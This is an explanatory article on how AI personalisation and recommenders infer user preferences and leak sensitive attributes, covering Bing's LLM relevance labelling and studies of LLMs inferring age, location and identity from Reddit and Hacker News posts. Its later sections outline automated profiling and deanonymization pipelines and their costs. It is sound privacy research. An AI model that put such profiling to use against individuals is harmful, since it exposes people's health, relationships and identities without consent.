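# How AI personalisation infers user preferences, and how recommendations can reveal sensitive profiles

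## How personalisation works and how facts about a user can escape

Personalisation means adapting a system's output to a user, based on what the user has told the system or what the system has inferred. A film service orders its front page differently for each subscriber, and a chatbot may suggest milder curries to someone who has mentioned small children. Both rely on a profile, which is the set of facts, preferences and guesses about a user that a system holds or assembles, as text, categories or numbers. Much of a profile is trivial, but some of it concerns sensitive attributes such as health, religion, political opinion, sexual orientation or financial distress, and people commonly want to control who knows these.

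The profile shapes the output, so someone who sees only a recommendation, an advertisement or a reply can sometimes infer a fact about the person who received it.

### Language models and recommender systems

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of finishing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's answers are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, until "right" or "around" becomes likely. Because several endings remain plausible, the model picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, so a single reply is noisy evidence of what produced it.

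The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by giving it tools such as a browser and a memory, so that it pursues a goal over many steps with less human oversight.

A recommender system chooses which items a person sees and in what order. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) defines the term broadly as any wholly or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to prioritise it. This covers search rankings as well as video feeds.

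*Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page explainer from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides recommendation into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. It then picks out promising candidates with a quick, shallow computation, because there can be billions of items. Next, it scores each candidate by the value of showing it to this user in this context. Finally, it reorders the results for other purposes, such as avoiding a run of items from the same source.

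The user enters mainly through the score. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the score comes mainly from forecasts of behaviour. The system estimates how likely this user is to click on the item, share it or respond in some other way, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + …

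Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. An item with a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.15. Another, with a 6% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share, scores 0.26 and ranks higher. The weights in this example are the same for everyone, but the platform computes the probabilities from one user's record, so a high position on the page is in effect a visible prediction about that user. KGI's *Better Feeds* criticises platforms that tune their systems to maximise clicks and likes. Such tuning rewards any pattern that predicts a click, whether it is tied to gardening, illness or debt.

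*Privacy in LLM-based Recommendation* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes recommenders that use a language model to prepare the data, score the items or make the recommendation itself.

### One request, step by step

Dana, an invented user, asks an assistant to find a restaurant, "somewhere quiet", for Friday's dinner with colleagues, and to draft a message proposing it to them.

A user's request is only the newest of many signals. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into what the system had before the task began (identifiers, demographic details, earlier conversations and feedback) and what arises during the task, such as corrections, ratings or the timing of a response. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) adds uploaded files, voice recordings, button clicks and session length. For example, Dana's account already holds months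 of clicks on alcohol-free recipes and one question about whether vanilla extract contains alcohol.

Next the system works out preferences. "Somewhere quiet" is an explicit preference, which it can use directly. Dana has never asked for places that suit non-drinkers, so the system has to infer that implicit preference from behaviour. Xu and colleagues note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers frequently turn to implicit ones.

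A personalisation system can infer a user's habit without inferring the reason for it. A user who avoids alcohol may be pregnant, follow a religious rule, take medication, be recovering from dependence, or dislike the taste. If the system stores a reason such as pregnancy, rather than just "avoids alcohol", it has recorded a guess about a sensitive attribute, and the guess may be wrong.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two hops. The first extracts facts that the user stated. Deployed assistants such as ChatGPT keep these facts from one conversation to the next and call them memory. The second hop derives conclusions that the user never stated.

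The form of a user profile varies between systems. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a structured file of predefined, initially empty categories that a language model fills and refines as conversations go on. A system can also work without such a file by searching old conversations when a request arrives and adding the relevant parts to the request, so the profile exists only while the system produces its answer.

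Then comes the adapted output. Xu and colleagues write the behaviour of an ordinary agent as π(a | s, h), and that of a personalised one as

π(a | s, h, p)

Here π is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible action a. The outside situation, s, includes the request and any results from tools, h is the context the agent has built up so far, and p is its representation of this user's preferences. The same request can therefore lead to different outcomes for different users. Dana's assistant picks three quiet restaurants and drafts a message that praises their alcohol-free menus. When Dana sends it, the system treats that as approval and strengthens the stored preference for next time.

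All the personalisation comes from the added p, which also makes leakage possible. If changing p changes the probabilities of the actions, anyone who sees an action learns something about p, as Dana's colleagues just did.

### What escapes, and to whom

Direct leakage happens when the user or the system tells someone the sensitive fact itself. For example, a tenant tells an assistant about a depression diagnosis and later asks it for a letter to the landlord about late rent, and the letter mentions the diagnosis.

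Indirect leakage happens when someone works out a fact about a user that nobody has stated. Inference from inputs uses what the user wrote, searched for or clicked. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She doesn't describe her job, her relationship with her manager or an illness, yet a language model can plausibly infer something about all three. Inference from outputs uses what the system recommended, advertised, wrote or did. For example, someone who borrows a partner's tablet and finds a shopping app's front page full of prenatal vitamins may suspect a pregnancy.

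Published terms do not match these exactly. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, uses "contextual leakage" for harmless details that add up over time to something private. Its "personal-preference leakage" covers both replies that reveal a user's attributes and replies that only allow someone to infer them, so it mixes direct leakage with inference from outputs. Other work does the same, which hides a large difference between the two. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five personalised models on routine communication tasks and counted them separately. Leakage by inference exceeded direct disclosure by 16.8 percentage points on average, even when the recipient made only one guess per reply. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the sensitive fact itself would miss leakage by inference.

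Few studies of AI and privacy have focused on inference. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with either models reproducing their training data or protecting chats from direct exposure. The remaining 8% or so covered inferring personal attributes, leaks through agents, and piecing together scattered public details.

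How much anyone can infer depends on where they stand. The observer, meaning whoever draws the inference, may be any of these:

| Observer | What they can see of the inputs | What they can see of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, including staff who review chats | Everything the user types, uploads, says or clicks | Every reply and recommendation |
| A browser extension with access to the page | Text the user enters there | Whatever the page displays |
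| A court or an opposing party | Stored chats that an order covers | The replies in those chats |
| A thief after a breach | Whatever the stolen records contain | The same |
| An outside tool that an agent calls | The details the agent passes on | The action the agent requests |
| An advertiser | Usually only the audience it chose to target | Responses to its own advertisement |
| The recipient of a message | Nothing | The finished message |
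| Someone nearby, or sharing the device | Little or nothing | The screen, or a reply read aloud |

Several ways that facts about a user can escape are already documented. Mireshghallah and Li cite Google's notice that human reviewers read Gemini conversations, and two popular browser extensions, ChatGPT Writer and Merlin, that collect extensive user data despite their privacy claims. In January 2025 security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat history. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones users had deleted.

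An observer with the transcript has little need to study the outputs to learn about the user, because the transcript also contains the user's inputs. A colleague, landlord or partner may see only the output.

### Why an adapted output is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a single output can reveal about a user. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a shop's users are pregnant, and the shop shows a certain prenatal product to 30% of pregnant users and 0.5% of everyone else. The 0.5% might be midwives, people buying presents, and users shown the product by mistake.

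Among 100,000 users, 2,000 are pregnant and 600 of those see the product. Of the other 98,000, 490 see it. That makes 1,090 people with the product on their screens, and 600 of them, about 55%, are pregnant. In symbols:

P(pregnant | shown) = (0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.55

One glance at the screen has moved the probability from 2% to about 55%. Neither the user nor the shop has stated anything.

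The sighting is informative because of the ratio between the two display rates, 30 to 0.5, or 60 to 1. If the shop instead showed the product to 5% of pregnant users and 5% of the rest, the ratio would be 1, and the formula would give (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.05), which is 2% again. The sighting would then reveal nothing about pregnancy, however intimate the product. But a dull product, such as a brand of ginger biscuit, would reveal a pregnancy if the shop showed it mostly to pregnant users. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, works by keeping ratios of this sort close to 1.

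At 55%, 490 of the 1,090 people are wrongly suspected, so an employer or relative who acted on the sighting would be relying on odds little better than a coin toss. A second sighting would raise the figure to nearly 99% only if it were independent of the first, which it rarely is. Both come from the same profile, and a shop that has mistaken a midwife for an expectant mother will keep making that mistake. The observer also needs some idea of the rates. A provider can count them across millions of users, but the partner holding the tablet can only guess how the shop behaves, and that guess can be badly wrong.

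Absence is evidence too, though usually weaker. Not seeing the product lowers the probability in this example from 2% to about 1.4%.

### How researchers score an inference

To measure how well a model or a person infers something, researchers need a right answer to compare with. In search experiments, this may be a gold label, which is a judgement by the person who needed the information. Researchers score other judges against it. For an attribute such as age, the right answer may be what the user has said elsewhere.

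Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. This simple measure is easy to misread because it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common an attribute is in the group. The base rate affects how often a guess would be right without any evidence about the individual. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people in 1,000 have a certain illness. A program that answers "no" for everybody is right 900 times, so it scores 90% without using any information about individuals. A second program uses each person's messages and correctly identifies 60 of the 100 who are ill, but wrongly flags 60 of the 900 who are well, so it also scores 90%.

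| | Always answers "no" | Reads the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Well people wrongly flagged | 0 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Macro F1 distinguishes the two by scoring each group separately. For ill people, precision is the share of flagged people who are ill (60 of 120, or 0.50), and recall is the share of ill people whom the program found (60 of 100, or 0.60). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.55. The same calculation for well people gives about 0.94. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these two F1 scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one, and a program that finds no ill people gets a lower score.

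Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The second program would match the truth 80.4% of the time by chance, given how often it says "ill", so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. Always answering "no" gives chance agreement of 90% and a kappa of zero. Kappa can also measure agreement between two human judges when neither has the right answer.

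Top-3 accuracy is more lenient because it counts a success if any of three guesses is correct. That is reasonable for a person's home town, where thousands of answers are possible, but with four equally common age bands, naming any three at random already scores 75%. Every measure here has to be judged against what guessing would score. A score of 70% can be impressive for an attribute that splits people evenly, but for one that 90% of people share, it is worse than assuming everyone has it.

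*A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the bold claim that language models understand searchers' preferences better than humans do, and so pose a higher risk of privacy leakage. The claim is based on research in which language models excelled at producing labels that match the preferences of actual searchers, particularly compared with people with limited training.

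The conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the labels alone. Judging that a web page answers a query need not involve learning anything about who typed it, and a briefly trained labeller's judgements are a poor guide to what a suspicious spouse would notice. The low cost of using a model does give reason for concern. Mireshghallah and Li put the price of gathering one person's scattered public details with a language model at under a dollar a task, so a model that reads no better than a person could still expose people whom nobody would have paid a person to investigate. The question in each case is therefore when a model infers or reveals more than a human reader would.

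## Search at Bing: predicting which results a searcher prefers

Work at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave rise to the claim that language models understand searchers better than human annotators do. Since late 2022, Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers to judge how well web pages answer queries. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) describe and test the method in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*.

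### Relevance labels and who makes them

A relevance label records whether a result is useful for a particular search and searcher. Search companies need many labels to compare versions of an engine and train the program that ranks results. The best are gold labels, which come from the person who typed the query, but few people will stop to grade their search results. Companies therefore pay third-party labellers, who have to infer what the searcher wanted from the query and the page. *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025) points out that even assessors whose labels researchers treat as authoritative have to infer this.

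Labellers can consistently misjudge what searchers want. For example, someone who types a bank's name usually wants the bank's own site, but labellers who think the searcher wants information about the bank will favour articles over the home page. Buying more labels from them only repeats the mistake. Google gives its raters more than 170 pages of guidelines to prevent such errors.

Bing instead collected gold labels from searchers, tried different prompts (the instructions a model receives), and kept the prompt that produced labels closest to the searchers'. The model could then label everything else.

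### The TREC-Robust test

The public test of this idea used TREC-Robust 2004, a collection from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each of its 250 topics has a short query, a description of what the query means and a narrative that sets out which documents count as relevant. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", the narrative excludes documents that discuss only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. The assessors who labelled the documents had also written the topics, so Thomas and colleagues treat their labels as the gold standard, although the assessors had invented the information needs for the exercise.

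The sample contained 3,000 query-document pairs, 1,000 for each of the assessors' three grades: not relevant, relevant and highly relevant. An in-house version of GPT-4, then among the most capable models, read each pair and returned a score from 0 to 2. The researchers merged the top two grades and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the model agreed with the assessors. They made 32 prompts by switching five optional parts on and off, and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the prompts.

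| Optional part of the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| Include the narrative | +0.06 |
| Include the description | +0.01 |
| Tell the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Simulate five judges | −0.13 |

Trivial changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers paraphrased the best prompt in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious difference between the good versions and the bad ones. A score from a single prompt is therefore only one of a wide range of scores that GPT-4 could get.

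For comparison, they cite earlier studies in which people judged TREC documents a second time. Crowd workers scored between 0.24 and 0.52, workers in a controlled laboratory scored 0.58, and two groups of trained assessors agreed with each other at 0.52. GPT-4 did as well as people or slightly better with a good prompt, but worse than the crowd workers with the worst prompt. The comparison is loose because the studies used different documents.

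The even mix of grades in the sample also makes GPT-4 look more accurate than it would be in use. Assessors had marked only about 6% of all judged documents as relevant, compared with two-thirds of those in the sample. With the best prompt, 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels in the sample were right. At the same error rates on the full collection, it would mislabel so many irrelevant documents that only about a third of its "relevant" labels would be right, and kappa would fall from 0.64 to about 0.40.

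Many such errors cancel out in averages. When Thomas and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to rank the 110 sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC, the top three were the same as under the human labels. The labels were much less reliable for finding the individual queries on which a search system did badly. That is acceptable to a search company, which mostly needs averages, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn about one particular searcher, who needs the individual judgement to be right.

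### The comparison at Bing

At Bing, employees, contractors and members of the public rated results from searches they had made to meet real needs. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, with the full results page in view. Bing turned these ratings into about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other, drawn from about fifty countries and ten languages. A labeller gets a pair right by giving the preferred result the higher score.

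| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost | Throughput | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 | Hours |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 | Hours to days |
| Employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 | Hours to days |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times | Minutes to hours |

Thomas and colleagues do not give absolute accuracies. If the percentages are proportional gains and typical crowd workers got 60% of pairs right, GPT-4 got about 77% and employees about 74%. If the crowd got 75%, the figures would be 96% and 93%. In both cases GPT-4 was well ahead of the ordinary crowd but only slightly ahead of the employees, who were mainly scientists and engineers working on search measurement. The comparison has no margins of error, so it is uncertain whether GPT-4 was really more accurate than the employees.

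The GPT-4 figure also comes from the prompt that did best in Bing's private experiments. That is a fair way to choose a prompt, and the TREC data suggest that the choice carries over to new material. The researchers split their TREC sample in half at random 1,000 times, and each time the prompt that did best on one half beat the plainest prompt on the other. But the +28% reflects careful tuning against searchers' own answers, and an untuned prompt might have done much worse.

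Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on these labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in a single step. Bing still has trained assessors relabel a sample every week. The pattern of disagreement between the assessors and the model rarely shifts sharply, but when it does, Bing's investigators side with the humans as often as with the model.

### Later models, and the case against replacing people

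Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, reran the 3,000-pair test with models that anyone can download. All but two matched or beat the original 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. Pinterest also uses model-made labels, to measure the effect of changes to its search (*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, 2025). *UMBRELA* (2024) is an open-source reproduction of Bing's labeller. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested UMBRELA at TREC and concluded that its labels could replace fully manual ones for comparing search systems.

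Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The human and automatic rankings of all 75 systems agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) But bad systems are easy to tell from good ones, which raises tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51.

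An automatic judge is also easy to game, because a program that can grade results can also rank them. One team deliberately ordered its results by a language model's judgements, and came fifth under the automatic labels but 28th under the human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results with the same labels that the evaluation used. Twelve systems got nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, under the automatic labels, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human ones. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40.

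Their more basic objection is that relevance means usefulness to a person, so only people can set the standard. Bing's practice largely fits this view, because its gold labels come from searchers and the model is only a cheap way to extend them to more results.

More recent work has found other differences between models and people. Keller and colleagues used four models as judges and gave them only the query. The models marked 71% and 63% of the passages in two TREC collections as relevant, while human assessors had marked 44% and 32%. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that models and people often pick out different parts of a relevant document as useful, so a model may reach the right label for a reason the human judge would not recognise. It concludes that models can reduce the human work considerably but cannot replace human assessors.

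Across several generations of models, relevance judgements have also remained more reliable on average than individually. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined the labels of several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined labels ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with them less closely on individual requests. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes much the same pattern in earlier work on Portuguese.

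The newest comparison, from November 2026, is *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 against NIST assessors on seven TREC collections. Only 3.5% of its TREC-Robust documents were relevant, which is close to what a real labeller would face. Agreement on those documents was just under 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. GPT-4 scored 0.64 in the earlier test, but its error rates there would give only about 0.3 with so few relevant documents. The newer model is therefore probably a good deal better, though it still often disagrees with the assessors.

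Agichtein and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, write three programs per topic to label the documents. The programs were typically about 70 lines long and consisted largely of keyword rules. Each one graded every document, and the researchers averaged the grades. On three collections of web queries, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Sonnet did. Writing them cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per topic, and they could then label more documents without further calls to a model.

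### From better labels to a higher risk of leakage

Chen and colleagues argue, based on the Bing result, that models understand searchers' preferences better than humans do and so pose a higher risk of privacy leaks.

GPT-4 was only slightly better than Bing's employees at predicting which results a searcher preferred, and none of the people in the comparison knew the searcher, so "better than humans" is too broad a claim.

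The larger problem is that the conclusion uses "preference" in a different sense from the Bing test. In the test, it means a choice between two pages for one query, while in a user's profile it means a lasting fact about the person. Someone deep in debt, a law student and a small trader whose customer has stopped paying might all search for "how to file for bankruptcy" and prefer the same clear official guide. A labeller who picks that guide would be right about all three preferences without learning which searcher is in financial trouble.

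Keller and colleagues make this point formally about their own work, in which models wrote fuller descriptions of what a searcher might have wanted:

R(T̂, D) ≈ R(T, D) does not imply P(I | T̂) ≈ P(I | T)

Here T is the original description of the need, T̂ is the model's version, and D is the set of documents. R stands for the labels that follow from a description, and I for the need in the searcher's mind. Two descriptions can lead to nearly the same labels but describe different needs. Keller and colleagues therefore say their results do not show whether such descriptions would be useful for studying individual searchers.

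Nobody asked GPT-4 about the searcher either, and Thomas and colleagues note that the topics did not call for any personal data. The keyword programs of 2026 list phrases to look for in a document and contain no information about the person searching, yet on some collections they produce labels as good as a leading model's. Opus 5.5 interpreted the topic of each query to write the rules, without needing to infer anything about the searcher.

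To test the survey's claim, researchers would have to give models and people the same queries, ask both for a private fact that the searcher could confirm, and compare the answers with the base rate. Thomas and colleagues did not set out to do this. Other researchers have since compared how well models and people infer personal attributes, using Reddit posts and Facebook advertisements.

The Bing study supports the claim that a model can judge the intent behind a query cheaply and at scale. That intent is sometimes sensitive. Suppose someone types "can they smell it at work". A labeller who correctly prefers a page about alcohol on the breath to one about office perfume rules has guessed something the searcher might well want to hide. This is inference from inputs, and the observer is the search provider, which already holds the query.

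The evidence is less clear on how well models guess intent from a query alone. When Thomas and colleagues left out the description and narrative, GPT-4's best kappa fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. However, TREC topics are public and fairly plain, and the researchers expect less accurate labels on ordinary queries that come without an explanation. Keller and colleagues saw a much bigger drop, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 0.56 on the three TREC-Robust grades with the assessors' own topics and 0.31 with a description that a model had generated from the query.

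A system that learns from one person's judgements comes closer to building a profile. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) argues for training a small model on the labels for a single topic. One assessor usually labels a whole TREC topic, so the model also learns that assessor's own sense of relevance. Agichtein and colleagues put the agreement between such classifiers and the assessors at 0.81 to 0.88, after training on 64 to 256 labels per topic. The extra accuracy here does come from information about an individual, but the classifier learns only how that person judges documents on one subject.

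Of the Bing figures, cost bears most directly on privacy. GPT-4 matched the employees at 1/160 of their cost, so a provider can afford to interpret far more queries. Thomas and colleagues also suggest, but had not tested, using models to label private collections that companies cannot let human assessors read. This would spare people from having a stranger read their documents, but it would also allow automated judgement of material that was previously inaccessible because no outsider was allowed to see it.

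## Reddit posts: inferring personal attributes from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models read a person's comments on Reddit, a discussion site where most members use pseudonyms, and guess the writer's age, home town, income and other attributes. This is inference from inputs, and the observer can be anyone who copies public posts.

### The PersonalReddit experiment

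The researchers started with more than a billion comments from 2012 to early 2016. They kept those from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where people are likely to reveal personal details, such as forums for a city, a profession or new parents. This left about 1.6 million users. Labellers read comments by users drawn at random from this group and assembled PersonalReddit, a collection of 520 profiles with 5,814 comments. They looked for profiles that contained personal information, so the average Reddit user may reveal less than the people in the collection.

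For each profile, the labellers recorded whichever of eight attributes they could work out. They also rated their certainty and the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. A difficulty of 1 means the writer states the fact outright, while 5 means a person needs a search engine and considerable effort to infer it. The main test used the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about, about two per profile.

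Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then made three ranked guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and at least one of its three guesses matched for 95.2%. Meta's Llama 2 matched 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest.

| Attribute | Form of the answer | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two options | 279 | 97.8% |
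| Place of birth | Free text | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | Four options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | Number or range; an exact guess may be five years out | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | Six options | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | Five bands | 40 | 62.5% |

The location score is the most impressive, because a blind guess at a person's city would almost always be wrong. The top-3 figure is less impressive, because about a quarter of the labels are for a person's sex, and a model that lists both options is always counted as correct on those.

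To protect real users, Staab and colleagues illustrate the method with invented comments modelled on real ones. In one, the writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and always having to wait there for a hook turn. In a hook turn, a driver turning right waits on the left side of the road, which keeps the middle clear for trams. GPT-4 named Melbourne, which is known for hook turns. The commute also suggests that the writer lives there, since a tourist might mention a hook turn but is unlikely to wait at the same one regularly.

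Another invented writer mentions finishing school in Switzerland and then having to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the start of Swiss military service, which is compulsory only for men. The comment therefore reveals the writer's sex without mentioning it.

The models could in principle have memorised the comments during training, along with other facts about their authors. To check, the researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 long comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced little except well-known jokes, web addresses and similar material.

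### What the human comparison measured

Staab and colleagues used the human labellers' answers as the ground truth and did not check them with the Reddit users. Their experiment therefore could not show that a model was more accurate than the labellers, although they describe the models as close to human labellers and sometimes better. GPT-4 was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with a label, even if it was right about the person. If a teenager posed as a 30-year-old and was labelled "30", a model that also guessed 30 would be marked correct.

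The labellers, who co-wrote the paper, also had advantages over the models. They could see which subreddit each comment came from, while the models could not. They had software that highlighted names and places, and they could use search engines for difficult cases, though not language models. They needed the subreddit's name to assign 51 of the labels. GPT-4 inferred many of those from the text alone, which is the study's best evidence that the model detected clues people missed.

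The researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, which gives a rough human benchmark. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, or 90%. GPT-4's 85.5% is a little lower, but it rises to 92.7% on the 222 attributes where the labellers agreed. So GPT-4, with less information, agreed with a labeller nearly as often as another labeller did. These figures measure agreement, so both labellers and GPT-4 could still be wrong about the same person.

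The score excluded attributes that the labellers left blank, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes up an answer when the comments contain no evidence. This matters because such an answer could wrongly describe someone as poor or divorced.

Staab and colleagues also measured GPT-4's accuracy against independent answers, using data from a 2018 competition to identify the sex of Twitter users. Half the users were men and half women, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 got 90% right, while the best specialised program in the competition had scored 82% on a different sample.

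The comparison with people is clearer on cost and time. Two labellers spent a combined 112 hours on PersonalReddit, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed it in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The paper reports that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares the labellers' combined hours with the running time of eight parallel processes. Each process was about 30 times as fast as a person, though adding processes is much easier than hiring labellers.

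### Newer models, and dividing the work

PersonalReddit is private because its profiles are sensitive. *SPARC* (2026) explains that later researchers often instead use SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 Reddit-like comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Since the people are invented, their attributes are known.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used SynthPAI to compare Staab's single prompt with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One agent plans, one collects posts, one extracts personal details from small batches of posts, and one resolves contradictions.

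| Attribute | Single prompt, GPT-4 | Single prompt, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-4 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised scores by only a few points, while dividing the work raised GPT-4's occupation score by more than 20 points. GPT-4 could evidently make many of these inferences already, but missed them when it had to read everything at once.

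AutoProfiler infers personal attributes without needing a preset list. When Du and colleagues ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, with an average of 857 posts and comments each, it produced about 86 attributes per person. More than half were sensitive matters, such as health or family troubles, that would not directly identify anyone. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and accepted nearly all. But they had no independent facts about these users, so this test has the same weakness as PersonalReddit.

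Recent models can still be confidently wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged writers' ages and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The test used only three texts, chosen to run against stereotype, so it can't show how common such errors are.

### From attributes to names

A few attributes together can single out one person. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable and searched LinkedIn, a professional networking site, for people who matched. They narrowed each user to fewer than five candidates. For one user, only one person matched on location, occupation, education and gender.

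Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole process with a web-searching agent. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are hiding, so the 67% success rate is likely too high for truly anonymous accounts.

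The researchers also matched known LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the system had to link two halves of a Reddit user's film discussions. With 90% of matches correct, it found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

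Lermen and colleagues say that models don't necessarily exceed human ability here, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but that they lower the cost. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested this in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), using volunteers who had agreed to be investigated. Agents and professional investigators answered intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and locations. The agents matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), put the figures at about $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the professionals.

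This study is a much better comparison than PersonalReddit because its volunteers knew the truth about themselves. It found that the agents were as good as the professionals and far cheaper. In a second part, the agents wrote full dossiers, which 爱范儿 says cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. One dossier exposed an affair by showing that two relationships had overlapped. However, these agents could search everything public about a person, so their success is weaker evidence of what a few anonymous comments reveal.

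Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) removed the web search and gave the model a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

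Here the models do rely on their training data. The conference reviews were not in that data, but other writing by the same people probably was. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it described as completely unfamiliar, and it never identified a Reddit account with no earlier activity in the subreddit. Someone who posts rarely therefore has considerable protection against this method. For a prolific writer, deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

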